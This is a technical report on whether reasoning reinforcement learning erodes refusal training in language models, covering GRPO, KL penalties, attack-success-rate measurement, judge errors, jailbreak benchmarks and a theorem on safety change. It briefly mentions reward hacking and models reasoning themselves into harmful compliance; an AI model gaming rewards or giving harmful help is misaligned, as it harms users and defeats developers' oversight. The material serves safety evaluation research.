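# The safety tax of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning

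## Reasoning reinforcement learning and refusal training

Reasoning reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of some large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, a checking program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, and they solve much harder problems than their predecessors. Many of them had already learned, at an earlier stage, to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons. The later stage does not reward refusals, so the models may become less likely to refuse such requests as they get better at mathematics. Researchers disagree about the size and cause of this effect, and in some cases about whether it happens at all.

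### The order of training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its weights determine. The weights are billions of numbers that every stage of training adjusts. The first stage, pretraining, sets them so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), its report on the reasoning model R1. A model that has had only pretraining is a base model. It continues a text in whatever way is likely, and it may well provide dangerous instructions when asked, because the pretraining objective puts statistical likelihood ahead of safety (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

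Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. Refusal training usually happens in the same phase, and its simplest form also trains the model on examples. Most safety methods collect prompts on sensitive topics, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

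Developers can also teach refusal through rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. If people prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for a poison, refusals score well. Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Written rules can replace some of the human judgments. In Constitutional AI, which Srivastava and Aggarwal class as feedback from AI systems, the model criticises and revises its own outputs against a list of principles. For R1, DeepSeek trained a classifier on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and used the classifier's score as the reward.

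An instruct model is a model that has had instruction tuning, usually along with refusal training. Developers sometimes place a separate filter around such a model, but the refusals discussed here come from the model's weights, so any further training can change them.

DeepSeek started reasoning training from a base model, whereas the simplest order puts it last, on top of an instruct model that already refuses. It trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly on V3-Base, with no instruction tuning beforehand. For R1, it fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples in a conversational style, ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, did another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning problems with general requests. The safety classifier supplied rewards only in the last 400 of that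 round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept this part short because longer training against learned preference rewards made reward hacking more likely, in which the model finds outputs that score well without being good.

The order of training matters for any claim that a model has lost something. A reasoning model should be compared with its parent, the model from which it was trained. R1's parent is V3-Base, while the instruct model V3 is closer to a sibling. The literature often blurs this distinction. Wang and colleagues describe current reasoning models as built on chat models such as V3, and *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the step from V3 to R1 as its example of reasoning training. If R1 refuses less often than V3, the gap may include refusals that R1 never learned as well as refusals that it learned and lost.

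### How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) depends on a verifiable reward, which a simple program can compute without a learned judge. To train R1, DeepSeek assembled about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the program runs the solution against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It gave equal weight to a second reward for answers in the required format, with the working between designated tags. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

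R1 and many later models were trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that uses these rewards to update the model's weights. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the rewards still came from a learned reward model, so GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate techniques that work well together. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the others in the group.

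Take a short problem: a coat costs 40 dollars after a discount of 20 per cent, so what did it cost before? The right answer is 50. Suppose that the model writes four solutions, which end in 50, 48, 50 and 32. Two are correct, and the rewards for accuracy are 1, 0, 1 and 0. (If all four keep to the required format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and leaves the comparison unchanged.) GRPO computes for each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

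$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The average here is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 48 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 50 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 32 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Training then raises the probability of the two solutions with advantage +1 and lowers that of the other two. Correct answers get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the four were correct, it would get about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a later version that omits the division by the standard deviation, which would give +0.5 and −0.5 in the coat example.

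Every token of a solution receives the same advantage. If the first solution reached 50 by sound algebra and the third by a mistake that happened to give the right answer, both count as equally good, and all of their wording becomes slightly more likely. A response that declined to solve the problem would earn 0 for accuracy, the same as a wrong answer.

Two further terms limit how far the weights move. In the form that DeepSeek used for R1, the quantity to maximise is

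$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big]$$

where *G* is the number of answers in the group and *ρ* is the probability of an answer under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip removes the incentive to go on raising a good answer once *ρ* passes 1 + *ε*. DeepSeek set *ε* to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which on this formula lets an answer become eleven times as likely before the clip takes effect.

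The last term, the KL penalty, penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model. It is the only part of the objective that refers to an earlier version of the model, but in practice it does little to protect earlier training. For an answer whose probability has doubled since the reference, DeepSeek's estimate of the divergence is about 0.19. With the coefficient *β* at 0.001, the value for R1, the penalty is about 0.0002, while the same doubling adds 1 to the reward term for an answer with advantage +1. The coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* was forty times larger, but the penalty was still small. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the model. The penalty covers only answers to the training questions, which in the reasoning stage are all mathematics, code, science and logic,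 so a change in how the model responds to a request for a poison would not be penalized. Other developers omit the term, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to encourage exploration.

These details matter because of the scale of the training. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

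### Reasoning models that never had reinforcement learning

Developers can train a reasoning model more cheaply by using solutions from an existing one. They have a strong reasoning model solve many problems, then train another model to reproduce the written solutions by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is called reasoning SFT, and also distillation when the solutions come from another model. The student model generates no answers of its own during this training and receives no reward. Reasoning RL, by contrast, is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it has just generated.

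DeepSeek released six such students with R1, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It fine-tuned each on about 800,000 examples and says it used only SFT, without reinforcement learning. Roughly three quarters of the examples are mathematics and code. Another 178,000 or so are general, including writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek's description of the data does not mention refusals.

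DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 per cent. For anyone without a very large model and the computing power to train it, distillation gave the better result with less computation. Many of the "reasoning models" that safety researchers study are distilled, including all three that Huang and colleagues tested.

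Even R1 was trained with a mix of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revisions cover R1, describes the second round of supervised fine-tuning as continuing from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced. But DeepSeek lists V3-Base as the starting point for that round in its training settings. If DeepSeek's list is right, R1 first learned to reason by imitating the outputs of an RL-trained predecessor, and only the final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning acted on its weights directly.

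The students' starting models also need to be identified carefully. DeepSeek's table lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the starting model for the largest student. The names it gives for the other five lack "Instruct", which suggests they are base models. Huang and colleagues, however, compare the 32-billion-parameter student with the instruct version of Qwen at that size, which they take to be its starting model. If the student started from a base model, as DeepSeek's table suggests, it had no refusal training to lose.

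A finding about distilled students is weak evidence on its own about reinforcement learning, because the data, the objective and often the parent model differ. Below, "reasoning training" refers to both distillation and reinforcement learning, and appears only where a source does not separate them.

### The open question, and two meanings of "safety tax"

Reasoning RL rewards correct answers in the required format and almost nothing else. The training problems include no harmful requests, so the model is rewarded neither for complying with them nor for refusing them. But an update that improves the model's algebra can still disrupt its refusals, because the same weights produce both.

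DeepSeek's tests show that reasoning RL can change behaviour it doesn't reward, though not consistently. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, V3-Base scored 58.6, while R1-Zero scored 46.6 after pure reasoning RL. But when DeepSeek ran reasoning RL on the version of R1 that had already been fine-tuned on conversational examples, the score hardly changed, from 71.7 to 72.0. Following format instructions is different from refusing harmful requests, and R1-Zero's drop may be partly due to the prompt template used in its training. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume either that unrewarded behaviour stays the same or that it must get worse.

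The term "safety tax" is now used for two different losses. Huang and colleagues coined it for the decline in reasoning they found when they gave reasoning models additional safety training. Wang and colleagues similarly define it as the general performance lost through safety fine-tuning, and they connect it with the older term "alignment tax", the decline that RLHF causes in skills such as translation and reading comprehension. This report calls the loss of performance from safety training the reasoning loss.

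The second loss is the reverse, a loss of safety from reasoning training. After this training, a model that could refuse harmful requests refuses fewer of them, or gives more harmful answers, than its parent did. Huang and colleagues also observed this loss, which their safety training was meant to undo, but they did not call it the safety tax. From here on, "safety tax" without further qualification refers to this safety loss.

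## How a loss of safety is measured, and what can be mistaken for one

To measure a safety loss, researchers send the same harmful requests to a reasoning model and its parent, then compare the share of requests for which each model gives harmful help. This share is called the attack success rate (ASR), even when the requests are plainly worded and involve no attack. If the parent's ASR is 10 per cent and the reasoning model's is 35 per cent, the safety loss is 25 percentage points. Both figures depend on the choice of requests, how the researchers ran the models and what judged the replies. If one of these suits one model better than the other, the resulting difference looks like an effect of training.

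### Harmful prompts and the judges that score the replies

Most sets of harmful prompts are small. StrongREJECT has 313, on subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods, and the HarmBench test set has 400. BeaverTails is larger, and Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, drew 1,000 prompts from it. HEx-PHI groups its prompts by the kinds of use that developers' policies prohibit. AdvBench, an older set, is still common, although many of its prompts are near-duplicates. Sets such as WildJailbreak consist of jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or disguised to get past a model's refusals. A model may refuse almost every plain request and still fail on jailbreaks, so its ASR on one kind of set is weak evidence of its ASR on the other.

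Refusal matching is the easiest way to score replies. A program searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts every reply without one as a success for the attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three chat models. Refusal matching gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0 per cent. When a language model scored the same attack for useful harmful content, the ASR was 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

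Trained classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples to judge replies, agree with human labels more often than refusal matching does. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four automatic methods with human labels on 272 replies from six reasoning models. Refusal matching agreed with the human label 70.2 per cent of the time, the HarmBench classifier 80.9 per cent, and Meta's Llama-Guard 88.2 per cent.

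Graded judges give marks. StrongREJECT is the name of a scoring method as well as a prompt set. In this method a general-purpose language model follows written instructions: it decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates it from 1 to 5 for specificity, *s*, and for convincingness, *c*. The score is

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 for both specificity and convincingness, which scores exactly 0.5, does not count. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, also use the StrongREJECT prompts, but with a rubric from the British and American AI safety institutes that gives a single mark from 1 to 5. They count any mark above 1 as harmful, which includes a mostly unhelpful reply with one non-trivial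 detail, since that gets a 2. A hedged, vague reply can therefore count as a success in their study but not in Nguyen and colleagues'.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR should be reported with a measure of over-refusal. Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" from the XSTest set. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) criticise papers on defences for rarely reporting both figures. They add that XSTest is small, and that some larger sets include requests a cautious developer might well want refused, such as one for an email that resembles a phishing attempt. They suggest CoCoNot, which has 1,306 examples similar to those in XSTest.

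### The wrong parent, and the missing stage

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to have become safer or less safe. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier judged that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, gave harmful answers to 62.6 per cent of the BeaverTails prompts. The rate was 26.1 per cent for the general base model of the same size and 14.3 per cent for the instruct model. A model trained from the mathematics model by reasoning RL had a rate of 52.6 per cent, 10 points lower than its parent's. The rate would appear to have risen by 26.5 points if the baseline were the general base model, and by 38.3 points if it were the instruct model, although the RL training did not start from either of those models.

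Reasoning SFT has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the largest of the students distilled from R1 with two Llama models, using GPT-4o to decide which of two replies was safer. The student was judged safer than the Llama base model but less safe than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it was fine-tuned from. Jiang and colleagues and DeepSeek both list the starting models for the five smaller students, and neither list includes an instruct model.

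A related mistake is to credit reinforcement learning with the effects of an earlier distillation. Yong and Bach list Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as a model trained by reinforcement learning, but explain in a footnote that Nvidia started from a model already distilled from R1. They compare it with the non-reasoning Qwen instruct model. That baseline suits their question of how often the finished model reasons its way into complying, but it cannot be used to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of distillation. The distilled model's own starting point is also uncertain. Yong and Bach give it as Qwen2.5-Instruct, while Jiang and colleagues give Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for the distilled model of that size.

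### Prompt format, thinking limits and thinking modes

An instruct model is trained to behave safely in a particular format. The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, and a system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation. Beyer and colleagues tested an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each request, running it against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several reasonable set-ups. The ASR was 77 per cent with the template that Meta recommends and 85 per cent with the default template of a popular software library. Without a system message it was 47 per cent, so in this case the omission made the model look 30 points safer than it did with Meta's template. These results are for requests under attack, and the effect on plain requests may be smaller or in the opposite direction.

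Cho and colleagues left out the chat template and system prompt for every model. They put each request between plain labels for user and assistant and added the phrase "Let's think step by step", reasoning that a bare format would not suppress harmful answers. But they had used the same format to train their own models by reinforcement learning, so the safety test's format was familiar to those models and unfamiliar to the instruct parents. If the parents refuse less often outside their template, the measured loss of safety is too small. A rerun with Qwen's own template would test this.

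With reasoning models, the researcher must also decide how long the model may think. Yong and Bach fixed thinking at 500 tokens in their safety tests but allowed up to 8,000 in some of their tests of ability. A model stopped at 500 tokens must answer before it has finished reasoning, and it is hard to predict whether that raises or lowers the ASR. Jiang and colleagues forced R1 and its students to skip thinking, to think for a sentence, or to continue for up to 10,000 tokens. All three changes made the replies safer than the default, and skipping thinking helped most. A limit on the whole reply causes a different error. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, there is no answer to score, and a judge that scores an empty answer as harmless will make the model look safer than it is.

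Some models let the user switch thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared without any difference in training. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that on AdvBench, the share of safe replies from Qwen3-8B was 99.0 per cent with thinking off and 97.3 per cent with it on. For Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B, the shares were 99.8 and 75.0 per cent. The same weights can therefore produce safety scores 25 points apart, a gap as large as many reported safety losses. With thinking on, 86.2 per cent of Pangu's replies were explicit refusals, so at least 11 per cent of its replies must have been refusals that the judge still marked unsafe. That could happen if the judge scored the reasoning along with the answer.

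The size of the gap also depends on the prompts. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B refused 100 per cent of plain AdvBench requests without thinking and 99.8 per cent with it. Under one kind of jailbreak, it refused 92.3 per cent without thinking and 57.4 per cent with it. The paper also compares DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as the reasoning and standard versions of one model, but they were trained separately from the same base, so the comparison doesn't clearly show the effect of thinking itself.

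### Judging the trace, and judging the style

An ordinary chat model produces an answer, while a reasoning model produces a trace and then an answer. When Llama-Guard scored the two parts separately for R1 and its students, Jiang and colleagues obtained these shares on the StrongREJECT prompts:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe trace | 22.4% | 34.8% |

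The models gave unsafe answers 36.5 per cent of the time. Counting responses with unsafe reasoning traces as well raises the figure to 58.9 per cent. If the parent model writes no trace, judging whole outputs therefore makes the measured loss of safety 22.4 points larger. On WildJailbreak, counting traces adds only about 8 points.

The content of traces matters in its own right when users can read them, as they can with R1, though OpenAI hides the traces of its reasoning models. *Chain of Risk* tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each and found throughout that traces added risk beyond the final answers. It distinguishes "leak" cases, where an unsafe trace precedes an answer that looks safe, from "escape" cases, where a harmless-looking trace precedes an unsafe answer. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs separate figures for traces and final answers.

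Even with answers alone, the judge can favour one model. Suppose that a judge misses a share *m* of the truly harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true share of harmful replies is *h*, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = h(1-m) + (1-h)f$$

If a judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate are the same for both models, it shrinks a real difference in safety but doesn't invent one. If the rates differ between models, it can report a difference that doesn't exist. Reasoning training can cause this because it changes a model's style, and judges react to style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 40 per cent of prompts, and the judge has no false alarms. If it misses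 10 per cent of the first model's harmful replies and 34 per cent of the second's, it reports harmful answers to 36 per cent and about 26 per cent of prompts, and the second model wrongly appears safer.

Measured gaps between judges are of a similar size. Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million replies with both the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT judge. The disagreement between the two varied by up to 24 points across four models, all derived from the same Mistral 7B model. Judges can also disagree about whether a model has become more or less harmful. Cho and colleagues compared OpenThinker-32B, a model made by reasoning SFT, with its parent. On hate-speech prompts, the average harm score from one judge rose from 0.54 to 0.90 on a scale of 0 to 4, while the share of replies that the HarmBench classifier marked as harmful fell slightly, from 6.7 to 5.6 per cent.

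*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that their average accuracy is only slightly above chance. The HarmBench classifier was right about 45 per cent of the replies of Llama-3.1-8B to unaltered requests, and about 58 per cent of those of a larger Gemma model. These figures are far below the 88 per cent that Jiang and colleagues found for Llama-Guard, but the samples differ. In the later study, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance figure therefore describes the doubtful replies. A model that hedges and half-complies produces more of these than one that refuses outright, so judge error probably affects the results for a reasoning model more than those for a parent model that reliably refuses.

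The effect of length alone is harder to isolate. Jiang and colleagues observed that unsafe replies from reasoning models tended to be longer than safe ones. Longer replies may contain more harmful detail, or Llama-Guard, which supplied the labels, may be more likely to flag long text. Their length histograms are consistent with both explanations.

### Small samples, repeated questions and pooled models

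Beyer and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 75 harmful answers to 150 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate of harmful answers runs from 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. The difference between two such models is noisier. If the two samples are independent, a gap of up to about 11 points can arise by chance. Testing both models on the same prompts usually narrows this margin if the analysis pairs their replies to each prompt. The smallest set that Cho and colleagues used has 40 prompts, so one reply changes the rate by 2.5 points.

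Chance also affects the measurement, because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A request with a 1 per cent chance per attempt therefore has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 50 unaltered requests, and a single attempt at each gave an ASR of zero under all three of their judges. With 100 attempts at each, half of the requests succeeded at least once by the graded judge's scoring. Among reasoning models, the largest R1 student gave safe replies 60.0 per cent of the time to the 60 prompts of a small StrongREJECT subset, but only 33.3 per cent of the prompts drew five safe replies out of five. Its ASR is thus 40 per cent if each reply is counted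 separately, or 67 per cent if a prompt counts as a success when any of its five replies is unsafe. Reinforcement learning also involves chance, since two runs from the same parent with different random seeds produce different models. One run per method therefore cannot show whether a difference of a few points is due to the method or to chance.

Averages over several models can hide changes in opposite directions. Cho and colleagues found that reasoning RL left harmfulness essentially unchanged overall, but their pooled result combines very different starting models. On the BeaverTails prompts, the harm rate of a 32-billion-weight instruct model rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent after reasoning RL, while that of the mathematics model fell from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent after training with a different algorithm. The mathematics model had little refusal behaviour to lose, and its large improvement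 can cancel several smaller losses among models that had more.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a chat model, Parent, with moderate refusal training, and uses reasoning RL on mathematics to turn it into a second model, Reasoner. The company also sells Sibling, which comes from the same base model as Parent but had much more refusal training. Four teams test Reasoner on the same 1,000 harmful requests.

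| Team | Baseline | Prompt format | Text that the judge scores | Baseline ASR | Reasoner ASR | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parent | Chat template | Answer | 22% | 24% | 2-point loss |
| B | Parent | Plain text | Answer | 45% | 35% | 10-point gain |
| C | Parent | Chat template | Trace and answer | 22% | 46% | 24-point loss |
| D | Sibling | Chat template | Answer | 5% | 24% | 19-point loss |

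Teams A, B and C tested the same two models. Team B dropped the chat template. Parent had learned to refuse inside that template and became much more compliant without it. Reasoner had practised mathematics in plain text, so the change affected it less and it appeared safer than Parent. Team C gave the judge Reasoner's whole output, and the judge flagged traces that discussed a harmful request in detail before declining it. Team D mostly measured how much more refusal training Sibling had received than Parent. Only Team A's figure measures how reasoning RL changed the answers that users would normally see, and its 2-point difference is well within the roughly 4 points that chance could produce with this many prompts.

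### A checklist for a before-and-after test

1. Use the direct parent as the baseline. If a distillation or other fine-tuning stage came before reinforcement learning, test the model from each stage.
2. Run each model with its own chat template and recommended system prompt, and report any other format separately.
3. Let the model finish thinking, and give the share of replies that a token limit cut off. Where thinking has a switch, test both settings, before and after training.
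4. Judge the final answer for both models. Report the trace as a separate result.
5. Use at least two judges of different kinds, and have people check about 100 replies from each model.
6. Measure over-refusal on harmless prompts alongside the ASR.
7. Use several hundred prompts or more, with several sampled replies to each, and give a confidence interval for the difference.
8. Repeat the training with more than one seed, and show the result for each parent before pooling.

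## What theory predicts when only correct answers are rewarded

Cho and colleagues worked out how reasoning RL would affect safety if training reached the exact optimum of its objective. If rewarded responses are as likely to be safe as unrewarded ones, safety doesn't change. If they are less likely to be safe, safety falls, and a short formula gives the size of the drop.

### The theorem and its proof

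The derivation treats writing as two steps. Given a prompt, the model picks a path *r*, meaning a general pattern for the response, and then writes the words. Each path has a success rate *g*(*r*), the chance that a response along it earns the reward of 1, and a safety rate *s*(*r*), the chance that the response is safe. Training changes how often the model takes each path and leaves both rates alone. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

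$$F(p)=\sum_r p(r)\,g(r)-\beta\sum_r p(r)\log\frac{p(r)}{p_{ref}(r)}$$

Here *p* is the trained model's distribution over paths, *p_ref* is the reference model's, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The best distribution multiplies each path's old probability by an exponential weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p^*(r)=\frac{p_{ref}(r)\,w(r)}{Z},\qquad w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_r p_{ref}(r)\,w(r)$$

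To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *g*(*r*) = *β* log(*p\**(*r*)/*p_ref*(*r*)) + *β* log *Z*. Put this into *F*, and the reference terms cancel:

$$F(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So *F* is largest when *p* = *p\**.

The effect on safety follows from the definition of covariance. The new model's average safety is the reference model's average of *s* times *w*, divided by its average of *w*. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

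$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{ref}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{ref}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{ref}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes an equality, so the formula also gives its direction. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. They present this as the normal case for verifiable rewards.

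### A worked example

Suppose a model has two possible paths for a harmful prompt. Before training, it refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Refusal has safety 1 and compliance has safety 0. If neither path earns a reward, both weights are 1 and the probabilities don't change.

Suppose compliance earns a reward of 1, which could happen if the request is for a malicious program and the tests check only that the program runs. With *β* at 0.5, the weight on compliance is *e*², or about 7.39.

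| Path | Before | Reward | Weight | Before × weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.549 |
| Compliance | 0.1 | 1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.451 |

The products add up to 1.639, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Refusal falls from 0.9 to about 0.55. The covariance formula gives the same change. The average of safety times weight is 0.9, and the product of their averages is 0.9 × 1.639 = 1.475. The difference, −0.575, divided by 1.639 is −0.351.

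Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound for cases where independence fails. The change in safety is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions. This divergence is the sum of *p\**²/*p_ref* over the paths, minus 1. In the example, it is about 1.37, so the bound is about 1.17. A rate between 0 and 1 can never change by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out in this case.

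The bound is loose because one step in the proof replaces the average of *s*² with its largest possible value, 1. The inequality also holds with the standard deviation of *s* in place of that 1. Here the standard deviation is 0.3, and 0.3 × 1.17 is 0.35, the true change. The match is exact only because the example has two paths, but the tighter version would be more useful in general.

### The size of the penalty

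The example uses a *β* of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic readable, but that is hundreds of times larger than the values in use. Cho and colleagues set *β* to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At 0.001, the weight on a rewarded path is *e*^1000, or about 2 × 10^434, and refusal in the example would fall from 0.9 to almost zero.

The penalty is this weak because a model can abandon a behaviour with only a small divergence from the reference. If it stops refusing altogether, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. At *β* = 0.001 the penalty is then 0.0023, while the expected reward rises by 0.9. At *β* = 0.5 the penalty would be 1.15, more than the gain in reward, so the optimal model would still refuse some of the time. With realistic settings, then, only the independence assumption in the theorem protects refusal. If compliance earned reward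 even slightly more often than refusal, the penalty would barely slow the loss of refusals.

Real training also stops far short of this optimum. Cho and colleagues used early stopping, and a model that never samples a rewarded path gets no signal to favour it. The theorem describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and the number of steps and the learning rate determine how close a real model gets to that point.

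DAPO, a variant of GRPO described in *BFS-PO* (2026), omits the penalty, as *AgentMath* does. Omitting it amounts to setting *β* = 0, where the theorem's formula is undefined. When Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-weight model in *Ring-Zero*, they penalised divergence from a frozen reference in the first stage of reinforcement learning and dropped the penalty in the second, because they expected it to restrict exploration.

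Other teams keep the penalty to stop training from collapsing. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training collapsed easily without it and that a *β* of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A coefficient that small can steady the updates, but it barely penalizes the model for losing a behaviour.

The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a fairly large *β* of 0.04, but its penalty measures divergence from a recent snapshot of the model. This limits how fast the model changes but doesn't tie it to its starting point. DeepSeek renews the reference every 400 steps, which has a milder form of the same effect. If the model reached the optimum and the reference were then renewed, the next round would apply the weights again. In the example with *β* = 0.5, one renewal would lower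 refusal from 0.55 to 0.14.

An older result suggests that the KL penalty may only limit how far training moves the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which a model was trained on an imperfect learned reward and scored by a better reward model. At a given KL distance from the starting model, the score was the same whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty only made the model stop moving away sooner, much like ending the run early. The paper notes that this result could be sensitive to training settings, and verifiable rewards may behave differently. If the result carries over, the penalty would preserve refusals no better than a shorter run.

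### Prompts that never earn a reward

Cho and colleagues defend independence by arguing that a well-designed reward is zero outside its target tasks, so it cannot favour unsafe answers. Their proof also treats each prompt as a separate optimisation problem. On a harmful prompt, every path has *g* = 0 and a weight of 1, so training does not change the path probabilities.

This argument works only if the harmful prompt is among the training prompts, and in reasoning RL it is not. The penalty, like the reward, is an average over the training questions (*The Choice of Divergence*, 2025, writes this out explicitly), so for any other prompt every distribution of answers is equally optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that refusal behavior stays the same in ordinary reasoning RL. Cho and colleagues' conclusion also requires the assumption that a model keeps its old answers on prompts outside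 the training set.

The assumption that training on some prompts leaves responses to others unchanged would hold for a lookup table with one row per prompt, but not for a network that uses the same weights for all of them. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), reinforcement learning meant to make models safer also affected their other abilities. With *β* at 0.0001, the model reached 99.7 per cent on the safety measure but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test. With *β* at 0.005, it best preserved its general abilities and still reached 98.3 per cent. This makes it plausible that a reward aimed at reasoning could damage safety.

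The assumption that training leaves each path's safety rate unchanged is also doubtful. It is true by definition if a path means the complete text of a response, because the same text is equally safe whichever model writes it. But the theorem is motivated by a small set of recurring patterns, such as working step by step, and training could easily change what the model writes within such a broad pattern.

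Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from the shared weights. They measure the loss on safety prompts, as the KL divergence between the model's old and new answers there. This can be large even when the divergence on the training prompts is small. For a small change Δ*θ* in the weights, the loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

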